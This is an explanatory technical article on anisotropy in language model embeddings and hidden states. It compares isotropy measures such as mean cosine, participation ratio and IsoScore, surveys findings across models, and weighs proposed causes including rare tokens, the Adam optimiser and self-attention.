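# Anisotropy in language model representations: when to whiten it away and when to read it

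## Isotropic position and how far language model vectors are from it

Language models represent text as vectors. These vectors are isotropic if they point in all directions equally often and vary by the same amount along each, and anisotropic otherwise. In real models, the vectors mostly point the same way, and most of their variation often runs along a few directions. Some researchers treat this anisotropy as a defect and remove it, often by whitening, a linear transformation that equalises the variance in every direction. Others think it carries information or affects the model's computation, and would rather interpret it.

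A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers learned in training. A series of layers then updates this vector using the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. To predict the next token, the model compares the hidden state from the last layer with the unembedding vector of every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and the scores determine the probability the model assigns to each token.

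The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The mean of a set of vectors, μ, is their average. Their covariance matrix, Σ, has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the off-diagonal entries are zero. The variances along the new axes, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, are the eigenvalues of Σ.

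### Definitions of isotropy

A distribution of vectors is in isotropic position when its mean μ is 0 and its covariance matrix Σ is the identity matrix I, so its variance is 1 in every direction. If the variance is the same in every direction but isn't 1, only the unit of measurement differs.

Mathematicians often state a slightly different condition, E[vvᵀ] = I, which uses the second moment without subtracting the mean. Since E[vvᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ, a distribution with a non-zero mean can satisfy it if the variance along the mean is correspondingly smaller. For example, if a vector is drawn at random from n vectors, each on its own coordinate axis at distance √n from the origin, the second moment is the identity, but the mean has length 1 and there is no variance along it. When whitening hidden states, it matters which condition the code enforces, because hidden states tend to have large means.

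Work on language models has added two more usages. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, call a distribution isotropic when Σ is proportional to I, wherever the mean lies. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used the word for vectors that spread uniformly over all directions from the origin. A round cloud far from the origin is perfectly isotropic by Rudman and colleagues' definition and about as anisotropic as possible by Ethayarajh's. This difference in definitions explains a fair amount of the dispute over how anisotropic a given model is.

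A nonzero mean can give vectors a high average cosine similarity even when their covariance is the identity. Consider a Gaussian cloud in the plane with mean (10, 0) and identity covariance. Its vectors all end near (10, 0), so the angle between any two of them is small. Their mean cosine, the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs, is about 0.99. Because the cloud is already round, subtracting the mean is enough to put it in isotropic position.

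The stretched cloud has mean zero and variances 100 and 1, so its points lie almost on a line. Half of them fall to the left of the origin and half to the right. A random pair is as likely to have a cosine near −1 as near +1, and the mean cosine is 0. Subtracting the mean changes nothing here, because there is no mean to subtract. (Averaging the squares of the cosines would expose the stretch. The result is 0.83, against 0.5 for a round cloud centred on the origin.)

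A set of hidden states can be anisotropic because the vectors share a common offset (a nonzero mean), because their variance differs across directions, or both.

### What the mean cosine measures

The mean cosine is among the most common measures of anisotropy, and a short calculation shows what it responds to. Write u = v/‖v‖ for a vector scaled to length 1. The cosine of v and v′ is the dot product u·u′. For independent draws the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

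E[cos(v, v′)] = E[u]·E[u′] = ‖E[u]‖².

The mean cosine is the squared length of the average unit vector. It is zero whenever the unit vectors cancel out, whatever the shape of the cloud. The covariance affects it only by scattering the vectors' angles around the offset. In the offset cloud, the vectors deviate from the horizontal by about 0.1 radians, so the average unit vector has length 0.995 and the mean cosine is 0.99.

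By the same formula, the average cosine between a vector and the shared direction is ‖E[u]‖, the square root of the mean cosine between pairs of vectors. A mean cosine of 0.6 therefore puts a typical vector roughly 39 degrees from the shared direction, which is not a narrow cone. At a mean cosine of 0.99, the angle is about 6 degrees.

Scaling each vector to length 1 also discards all variation in length. If hidden states differed mainly in their length along a shared direction, their variance could be very large and almost entirely in that direction, while their mean cosine stayed close to 1.

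### Measures of unequal variance

For the shape of the cloud one needs the eigenvalues. The simplest measure fixes a share of the variance, say 98%, and counts the principal components it takes to reach it, which is the smallest k with

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ 0.98.

The count is easy to grasp, but it depends on the threshold. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

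If m of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR = m. For the stretched cloud it is 101²/10,001, or 1.02. The effective rank uses the entropy of the eigenvalues instead of their squares. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ/(λ₁ + … + λₙ). This gives small eigenvalues a little more weight, and the result for the stretched cloud is 1.06. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use both measures and divide each by the number of eigenvalues to compare models of different width. They take that number to be the smaller of the dimension and the number of sampled vectors. This matters because a few hundred vectors span at most a few hundred dimensions, however large the space.

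IsoScore, the measure of Rudman and colleagues, looks more complicated. The procedure rotates the data with PCA, collects the n variances into a vector, rescales that vector to length √n, and takes its distance from (1, 1, …, 1), the vector that a perfectly isotropic cloud would produce. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value, √(2(n − √n)), gives an "isotropy defect" δ between 0 and 1. The score is then

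IsoScore = [(n − δ²(n − √n))² − n] / [n(n − 1)].

Nearly all of this cancels. Expanding the squared distance shows that n − δ²(n − √n) equals √(n·PR), and substituting it leaves

IsoScore = (PR − 1)/(n − 1).

IsoScore is the participation ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. Rudman and colleagues designed it to pass six tests. They argue that an isotropy score should not change when the data are shifted, uniformly rescaled or rotated. It should also fall towards zero as one variance outgrows the others, rise linearly with the number of dimensions in use, and give a sensible average for a mixture of a ball and a line (the "skewered meatball"). The mean cosine passed only the rotation test.

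Because the score is required to fall to zero as one variance grows, it can be low even when there is a great deal of structure in the directions that contribute almost nothing to the total variance. Suppose a cloud in 4,096 dimensions has 98% of its variance along one direction and the other 2% spread evenly over the remaining 4,095. Its participation ratio is 1.04, and one component covers 98% of the variance. Without that direction, the participation ratio is 4,095, and it takes 4,014 components to cover 98% of the remaining variance.

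An older measure responds to both forms of anisotropy at once. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) defines Z(c) as the sum of exp(c·v) over all the word vectors v, for a direction c of length 1, and takes the ratio of the smallest Z(c) to the largest. A ratio of 1 means that no direction stands out. In a series expansion of the exponential, the first-order term depends on the mean and the second-order term on the spread, so a ratio of 1 requires a zero mean and, to second order, equal spread in all directions. A drawback is that the exponential makes the ratio depend on the scale of the vectors. For the stretched cloud the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻²², but dividing every vector by ten raises it to 0.61 without changing the cloud's shape.

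| Measure | Offset cloud | Stretched cloud | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.99 | 0 | offset |
| Components for 98% of the variance | 2 | 1 | unequal variance, choice of threshold |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.02 | unequal variance |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.06 | unequal variance |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.02 | unequal variance |
| Ratio of smallest to largest Z(c) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²² | offset, unequal variance, length of the vectors |

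### The early findings

The first observations concerned static word embeddings, tables such as word2vec and GloVe that give each word one vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath found that the mean vector in such tables was between a sixth and a half as long as an average word vector. In word2vec, the mean vector had length 0.69 and the average word vector had length 2.04. If all the vectors had the same length, the mean cosine would be the square of the ratio of these lengths, about 0.11, so the offset was modest. After the mean was subtracted, roughly 10 of the 300 directions still dominated, and a word's position along the top two depended strongly on its frequency. When Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and a few top directions, the vectors did better on tests of word similarity.

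Ethayarajh extended the question to hidden states by running sentences from similarity benchmarks through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three language models from 2018 and 2019, and computing the mean cosine between randomly sampled words at each layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12, the last. The only layer without a clear offset was ELMo's input layer, which doesn't use context. Ethayarajh wanted to measure how much context changes a word's vector, and subtracted the mean cosine as a baseline. Without that baseline, a cosine of 0.95 between the same word in two contexts would suggest that context matters little, even if two random words had a cosine of 0.99.

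This led to the picture of hidden states in a "narrow cone", which later papers often repeated. Rudman and colleagues disputed it. On Wikipedia text, IsoScore stayed below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), which corresponds to a participation ratio of at most about 139 in a space of 768 dimensions. By this measure, the models used even fewer dimensions than earlier work had suggested. But the score did not drop noticeably in deeper layers, where the mean cosine rises, so the rise in mean cosine towards the top of GPT-2 looks more like a growing offset than a loss of dimensions. Individual coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198.

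Rudman and colleagues obtained much lower mean cosines than earlier studies. They drew 250,000 pairs, while some earlier studies drew as few as 1,000, and they attribute the gap to sampling noise. But noise can't be the main reason, because the average of 1,000 independent numbers between −1 and 1 has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the text and in how tokens were selected seem more likely explanations.

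Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) offered a different correction in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (roughly, curved sheets) among the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argued that isotropy exists once one accounts for this structure. To measure isotropy within clusters, one divides the vectors into clusters, subtracts each cluster's mean from its vectors, and applies an isotropy measure to the results.

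A cloud can be isotropic within each cluster but anisotropic overall. For example, two round clumps of unit variance centred at (10, 0) and (−10, 0) are each isotropic about their own centre. Together they have mean zero, variances of 101 and 1 along the two axes, and a participation ratio of 1.02, the same as the stretched cloud. The total covariance is the average covariance within clusters plus the covariance of the cluster centres, and the total alone does not determine the two parts.

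It is less clear whether real hidden states are locally isotropic. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) tested this with the Z(c) ratio. Splitting the hidden states into 20 clusters and centring each raised the ratio from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT, and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. For GPT-2, it rose only from about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁴⁷. Ratios that small reflect the length of GPT-2's vectors as much as their arrangement, because the exponential in Z(c) magnifies the effect of length. But the paper also plotted the GPT-2 vectors after centring, and they formed a cloud stretched along a horizontal line.

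Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that Cai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 because they measured isotropy with cosines. The formula for the mean cosine supports this suspicion, since centring a cluster pushes its average unit vector towards zero whatever the cluster's shape. Almost any cluster would therefore pass a test of local isotropy based on the mean cosine.

### Present models

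BERT and GPT-2 are now small and old. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compare ways to measure how much a model shares representations across languages, and report two diagnostics for 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages through each model and sampled 10,000 tokens per language. They then computed the mean cosine over 5,000 random pairs and the number of components needed to explain 98% and 90% of the variance. The figures below come from the layer where each model shares representations most across languages, which varies between models.

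| Model | Layer | Dimensions | Mean cosine | Components for 98% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10 | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 19 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 | 1,015 |
| OPT-6.7B | 19 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 | 2,144 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10 | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

The software never returns fewer than two components, so "2" means two or fewer.

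Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, have hidden states with the same number of dimensions and the same mean cosine, but their geometry differs. Two components account for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while it takes 3,477 to do so in OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B resembles the offset cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a large shared vector and plenty of variation in most directions around it. Qwen3-8B has the offset too, but its cloud is also extremely stretched.

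A high mean cosine is normal in the middle layers. Holmström and colleagues report that it exceeds 0.85 at mid-depth in all 21 models. In the BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, it rises quickly after the input, stays on a long plateau, and drops sharply in the last two layers. In XGLM-4.5B, unusually, it dips to 0.57 partway through the network.

The collapse to a few components is less universal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted components layer by layer in a range of models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers, where very few components covered even 95% of the variance, and recovered only at the very end. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. The collapse coincided with outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with values far larger than the rest. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B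 was around 8,000, whereas in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it stayed around 30 to 40.

This resembles the invented cloud with 98% of its variance in one direction, and the remaining directions still carry information. In the layers where Holmström and colleagues found the collapse, a linear classifier could identify the language of the text with 96 to 99% accuracy from the components outside the top two. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the participation ratio and effective rank in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and found some narrowing in the middle layers of all of them. A mid-network bottleneck is therefore probably common, and its severity varies by model family.

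Embedding vectors look quite different from hidden states. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embedding tables of six recent models:

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

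The length of a mean vector depends on the scale of the embedding table, so the lengths do not support Shravan's conclusion that GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, has about sixty times as much anisotropy as the next model, leaving aside the small SmolLM2-135M. For vectors of equal length r, the mean cosine is ‖μ‖²/r². A mean vector of length 21.99 with a mean cosine of 0.05 therefore implies that GPT-OSS-120B's embedding vectors are roughly 100 units long, compared with about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. By mean cosine, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six models.

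Except for SmolLM2-135M's, no embedding table in the set has a mean cosine above 0.13. In the Qwen3 family, the mean cosine is 0.02 for the embedding vectors of the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter model at layer 14. The models differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the offset in hidden states arises inside the network rather than in the embeddings.

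The choice of vector can matter just as much at the model's output. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, while averages of the token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453. An anisotropy figure for Mamba, or for any other model, is therefore meaningless unless it comes with the layer, the kind of vector and the text.

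### Defect or signal

The older view is that anisotropy is a defect. Mu and Viswanath treated the mean and the top directions as components to remove. Rajaee and Pilehvar call isotropy "a desirable property" of embedding spaces and say that without it, vectors can express less and classifiers built on them train more slowly. Ethayarajh was more neutral but found the degree of anisotropy surprising, because removing it had improved static embeddings.

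*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters, and so works against linear classification, which needs the classes to lie apart. In terms of covariance, the two are compatible if there are enough clusters to fill the space evenly. For example, three equal round clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane have a covariance proportional to the identity, however far apart they are. But with only two classes in 4,096 dimensions, moving them apart always adds variance along one line. Rudman and colleagues suggested that reducing isotropy might improve models, especially at language modelling. *Embracing Anisotropy* (March 2026) goes further, proposing in its subtitle to turn massive activations (extremely large values in fixed coordinates) into "interpretable control knobs".

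The two camps often fail to address each other's claims because they conflate three questions: whether anisotropy harms the model, whether it distorts measurements people make on the model, and whether it holds information worth reading. Mu and Viswanath's gains on word similarity, for instance, concern the second question. They show that the cosine of raw vectors measures meaning poorly, but not that a network computing with those vectors would work better if they were isotropic.

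The evidence so far mostly doesn't show that anisotropy harms language models. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) tested several methods for making the vectors of transformers more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. Holmström and colleagues found that Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the most anisotropic model families in their sample, were also the best at transferring what they had learned in English to other languages. They conclude that anisotropy harms certain measurements but not transfer itself. The families also differ in training data and much else, so this result doesn't establish that anisotropy is harmless, let alone helpful. Chakraborty and colleagues found that models with more concentrated variance tended to score higher on benchmarks, but they tested only eight models and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

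Rajaee and Pilehvar regard anisotropy as a defect, but they give a good example of dominant directions that carry information. In BERT, two uses of a verb in the same tense but with different meanings were slightly closer together, on average, than two uses with the same meaning in different tenses (a distance of 14.2 against 14.9). Removing the dominant directions of the verb vectors reversed the order, to 10.5 against 10.3. Those directions were noise for comparing meanings but useful for reading a verb's tense.

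## How training produces anisotropy

Whether anisotropy looks like a defect or a signal depends partly on its cause. Researchers have proposed four causes: the way training treats rare tokens, the optimiser, the self-attention mechanism, and a feedback loop that strengthens the directions that already have the most variance. Some of these explanations are compatible because they address different forms of anisotropy. Rare tokens and the optimiser would explain a common offset in the unembedding vectors, self-attention would explain an offset in the hidden states, and the feedback loop would explain unequal variance.

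### Rare tokens

During training, a language model predicts each next token of a text and adjusts its parameters according to how wrong it was. Let h be the last-layer hidden state and eᵢ the unembedding vector of token i. The model's probability for token i is given by the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h).

If token t comes next, the loss is L = −log pₜ, known as the cross-entropy. Its gradient with respect to eᵢ is

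∂L/∂eᵢ = (pᵢ − δᵢₜ)h,

where δᵢₜ is 1 if i = t and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient, by a step proportional to a learning rate η. The vector of the correct token moves by η(1 − pₜ)h, towards the hidden state. Every other token's vector moves by −ηpᵢh, away from it.

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) bases an explanation of anisotropy on this asymmetry. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push its vector away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states lie to one side of the origin, these pushes point in similar directions and the rare tokens' vectors move together. Most tokens are rare; in the paper's English–German translation data, more than 90% of words had a frequency below 1 in 10,000. The model trained on this data used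 weight tying, meaning a single table supplied both the embedding and unembedding vectors, and almost all pairs of its word vectors had positive cosines.

They formalized the argument for a token that never occurs in the training text. With all other parameters fixed, the loss depends on the token's vector e only through the average of log(exp(h·e) + C) over the hidden states h, where C is a positive constant for each h. This average falls whenever every h·e falls. So if some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving e further along v keeps lowering the loss, and the optimal e is infinitely long. Such a v exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them, does not contain the origin. They also proved that the best vector for a sufficiently rare token lies close to the best vector for an absent one.

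Layer normalisation makes the condition easy to meet. This operation shifts and rescales the coordinates of a hidden state to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain gⱼ and adds a learned bias bⱼ. The normalised coordinates sum to zero, so every hidden state satisfies

Σⱼ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ/gⱼ.

The right-hand side is the same for every hidden state. Unless it is zero, either the vector with entries 1/gⱼ or its negative has a negative dot product with every hidden state. But even a tiny offset satisfies the theorem's condition, and it would leave the mean cosine of the hidden states near zero. Llama and Qwen3 also use a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias, so they can't meet the condition this way.

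Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, traced most of the anisotropy of embedding vectors to a common shift. After they subtracted the mean, the vectors looked almost perfectly isotropic. Studies in this line have mostly measured anisotropy with the mean cosine and the Z(c) ratio. Both respond strongly to the mean, so these studies could have missed a good deal of unequal variance across directions.

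As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the mean cosine between word vectors to the loss as a penalty. This lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 2.0 points on WikiText-2, a small language-modelling data set. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) proved that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions, even with the penalty.

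### The optimiser

The rare-token argument counts the pushes but neglects their size. A push on token i has strength pᵢ, which for a rare token is usually tiny, while the occasional pull has a strength close to 1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, added up the gradients over the whole vocabulary:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − δᵢₜ)h = (1 − 1)h = 0.

Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every token. At each step, the unembedding vectors of many rare tokens move slightly in one direction, and those of a few frequent tokens move much further in the opposite direction. These updates cancel, so the mean unembedding vector never moves.

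The cancellation occurs because adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector adds c·h to every score, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the mean unembedding vector, so its gradient can't move the mean or bring it back if something else moves it.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, called the second moment, and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment of a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets a step about 100 times larger for the same gradient. This magnifies the pushes on rare tokens relative to the pulls on frequent ones, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean token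 vector drifts.

Their fix, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All tokens then share one effective learning rate, so their updates cancel again. They trained models with both optimisers, always with weight tying. The table shows some of the results, with standard Adam first in each pair. "Relative offset" is the length of the mean embedding vector divided by the average length of the vectors. "Word similarity" is the correlation, times 100, between the cosines of word pairs and human ratings of their similarity.

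| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative offset | Word similarity | Test loss | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 5 → 57 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 0.346 → 0.350 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 3 → 58 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 0.385 → 0.392 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 → 0.03 | 53 → 66 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 0.402 → 0.396 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 55 → 66 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 0.451 → 0.441 |
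| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 52 → 67 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 0.446 → 0.447 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 54 → 67 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 0.490 → 0.492 |

This is good evidence that Adam causes most of the offset in tied tables, because changing one line of the optimiser removes most of it. The evidence that the change improves models is much weaker. The smaller models improved on average over three runs each. The larger models, with only one run per setting, got slightly worse at the first data size and improved by only 0.001 or 0.002 with four times as much data.

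Coupled Adam also left the variance unequal across directions. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, the smallest singular value of the embedding table was 1.5% of the largest, so the mean square along the strongest direction was more than 4,000 times that along the weakest.

Some offset remains, and it grows with training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes it. Their calculation covers only the gradients that reach the embedding table through the output, but in a tied model the table also receives gradients through the input, and these need not cancel.

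Weight tying also carries the effects of training at the output into the input embeddings, because both use the same table. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, vectors in the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied run's unembedding vectors and 0.53 with its embedding vectors. Gradients from the output dominated the shared table early in training, and scaling up the gradients from the input reduced the bias towards the output.

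If the offset arises at the output, an untied embedding table should have little of it. This fits Shravan's measurements, in which the untied Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest mean cosines. But Gemma-3-1B, whose family ties its tables, also had a low mean cosine, so tying doesn't always produce a large offset.

### Self-attention

None of this accounts for the hidden states, whose offset seems to arise mostly inside the network.

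In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) looked for anisotropy in models where rare tokens are an unlikely cause, such as those that read and write bytes and so have a vocabulary of only a few hundred symbols. They ran Wikipedia text through five character- or byte-based models and computed the mean cosine at each layer. All five were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that read and wrote only characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the others.

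Speech models gave a similar result, with a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model tested. Results for image models were mixed. Two image transformers, MiT and ViT, had low mean cosines throughout, as did most of the convolutional networks tested for comparison. So anisotropy doesn't require a skewed distribution of words, but calling it "inherent" to transformers is too strong, because MiT and ViT largely lack it.

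Godey and colleagues also tested whether a common drift explains the anisotropy in each model by checking whether the length of the mean hidden state correlates with the mean cosine across layers. For GPT-2, HuBERT and a few others, they found no significant correlation. Anisotropy in those models still involves a shared direction, because a high mean cosine always implies one. The length of the raw mean also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which can vary a lot from layer to layer.

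One experiment tested the effect of the architecture before training by adding the same random vector b to all the inputs of a single randomly initialised transformer block. The outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs, whatever the length of b. The offset also affected self-attention, where each token i has a query vector qᵢ, each token j has a key vector kⱼ, and the softmax of the dot products qᵢ·kⱼ over all j determines how much token i draws from each token. As b grew, more of the attention weight fell on a few tokens, although the effect was small when b was small.

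Godey and colleagues followed MultiBERT, a replication of BERT with saved checkpoints, through training. An attention head's average query and average key tended to point in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones. The dot products between queries and keys grew in magnitude, and attention sharpened. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the drift of the queries and keys helps to produce it.

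The proposed mechanism needs a correction, because part of this drift has no effect on attention. Write k̄ for the average key:

qᵢ·kⱼ = qᵢ·k̄ + qᵢ·(kⱼ − k̄).

For a given query, the term qᵢ·k̄ is the same for every key j, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. A shared offset in the keys therefore doesn't change the attention weights, and alignment between the average query and the average key can't sharpen attention by itself, however large it makes the dot products. A shared offset in the queries does change the weights if the keys vary along it, because it raises the scores of the same keys for every query. This probably sharpened attention in the untrained block, but it's still unclear whether it also explains the drift in trained models. In the MultiBERT checkpoints, the drift and the sharpening happen together, so either could be causing the other.

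### Directions that reinforce themselves

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured unequal variance as the share along the first principal component, λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λₙ), after subtracting the mean. In checkpoints of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, this share grew during training and then levelled off. It was highest in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, but fairly even across the layers of BERT and related models.

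They also estimated how many dimensions the hidden states fill locally, using the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. This number rose sharply early in training and declined later. Early in training, the hidden states therefore became more stretched overall while small neighbourhoods of them gained dimensions, so growing anisotropy at that stage doesn't have to mean that the representations are getting simpler.

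In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, starting with word frequency, for how a few directions come to dominate. They followed each token's embedding vector across checkpoints and measured its average distance from its own mean position. In six Pythia and SmolLM2 models, all causal decoders (models that predict each token from the ones before it), frequent tokens tended to stay closer to their mean positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and 0.1 for the larger. Even a correlation of −0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and the Adam optimizer's larger steps for rare tokens might produce the same pattern.

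The next step is geometric. Suppose that the vectors near some central point lie on a smoothly curved sheet. A small move of length t along the sheet changes the vector by about t in the directions tangent to the sheet, but only by something proportional to t² in the perpendicular directions, where the sheet bends away. Now consider a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. The gradient for the matrix is a sum over tokens,

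B = Σⱼ gⱼxⱼᵀ,

where xⱼ is the centred input and gⱼ the gradient that arrives from the layer's output. The perpendicular part of B is smaller than the tangent part by a factor of order t. Training therefore makes the layer more sensitive to the tangent directions, later signals depend more on them, and the next gradients favour them again. Because frequent tokens stay at small t, the effect should be strongest for them. Bernas and colleagues say that the argument is local and applies mainly to early training.

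They tested it on ten models: EuroBERT (210M and 610M), Pythia (160M, 410M and 1B), SmolLM2 (360M and 1.7B), OLMo-1B, Gaperon-1.5B and ModernCamemBERT. The tangent directions can't be observed, so they substituted the top principal components of activations from early checkpoints. They then divided the gradient's energy (its squared magnitude) per dimension in the subspace these components span by its energy per dimension in an orthogonal subspace with the same number of dimensions.

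Most of the ratios were far above 1, but they varied widely. In OLMo-1B, the ratio fell from 59 early in training to 22 late in training in the middle layer, and from 66 to 27 in the last layer. At the embedding input of Pythia-1B, it fell from about 4 million to 3,900. Late in training, EuroBERT-610M had ratios of 2.3 in the middle layer and 1.6 in the last.

To test significance, they compared the subspace with 20 random ones at right angles to it. The p-value is (1 + the number of random subspaces with at least as much energy) / 21, so it can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. Many of the results have exactly this minimum p-value, which means the chosen subspace had more energy than all 20 random ones. But a ratio of 10 and a ratio of 4 million get the same p-value, and no single result could stay significant after a correction for testing many layers and models.

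A more serious problem is that the ratio should exceed 1 almost automatically. The gradient's component along a direction is a sum of terms proportional to how far each xⱼ extends in that direction. If the incoming gradients gⱼ were unrelated to the inputs, the expected energy along a direction would be proportional to the activation variance along it, weighted by the size of the gradients. By construction, the principal components have more variance than the directions at right angles to them. The large ratios confirm that gradients follow the variance of the activations, which is one step of the proposed loop, but they don't show that the whole loop occurs or that the activations lie on a curved sheet.

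A companion test removed the subspace from the gradient and measured how much more isotropic the remainder became. Removing the principal components usually increased isotropy more than removing the comparison subspace did, with p-values as low as 6 × 10⁻⁸ across tokens, although late in training the gain was often small and in a few cases negative. This is further evidence that the same directions dominate activations and gradients, but the account doesn't explain why the outcome differs so much between models such as Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B.

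### The isotropic Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, which seems to contradict the idea that training leads to anisotropy. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop in the way earlier theories predicted.

Machina and Mercer's finding concerns the end of the network, where they conclude that these models optimise the final layer normalisation for isotropy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists their work among studies of the final token's last-layer representation and gives the measures as the Z(c) ratio and the mean cosine. A common offset affects both measures, and a final layer normalisation can easily remove such an offset because its learned bias can cancel the mean of its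 input.

Machina and Mercer refute the claim that every transformer ends up with anisotropic output representations, but their result is compatible with strong anisotropy in Pythia's earlier layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the top component's share of the variance inside Pythia-2.8B grew over training. Li and Subramani found that a few components dominate Pythia's middle layers, and that the variance spreads across more dimensions again only at the end of the network.

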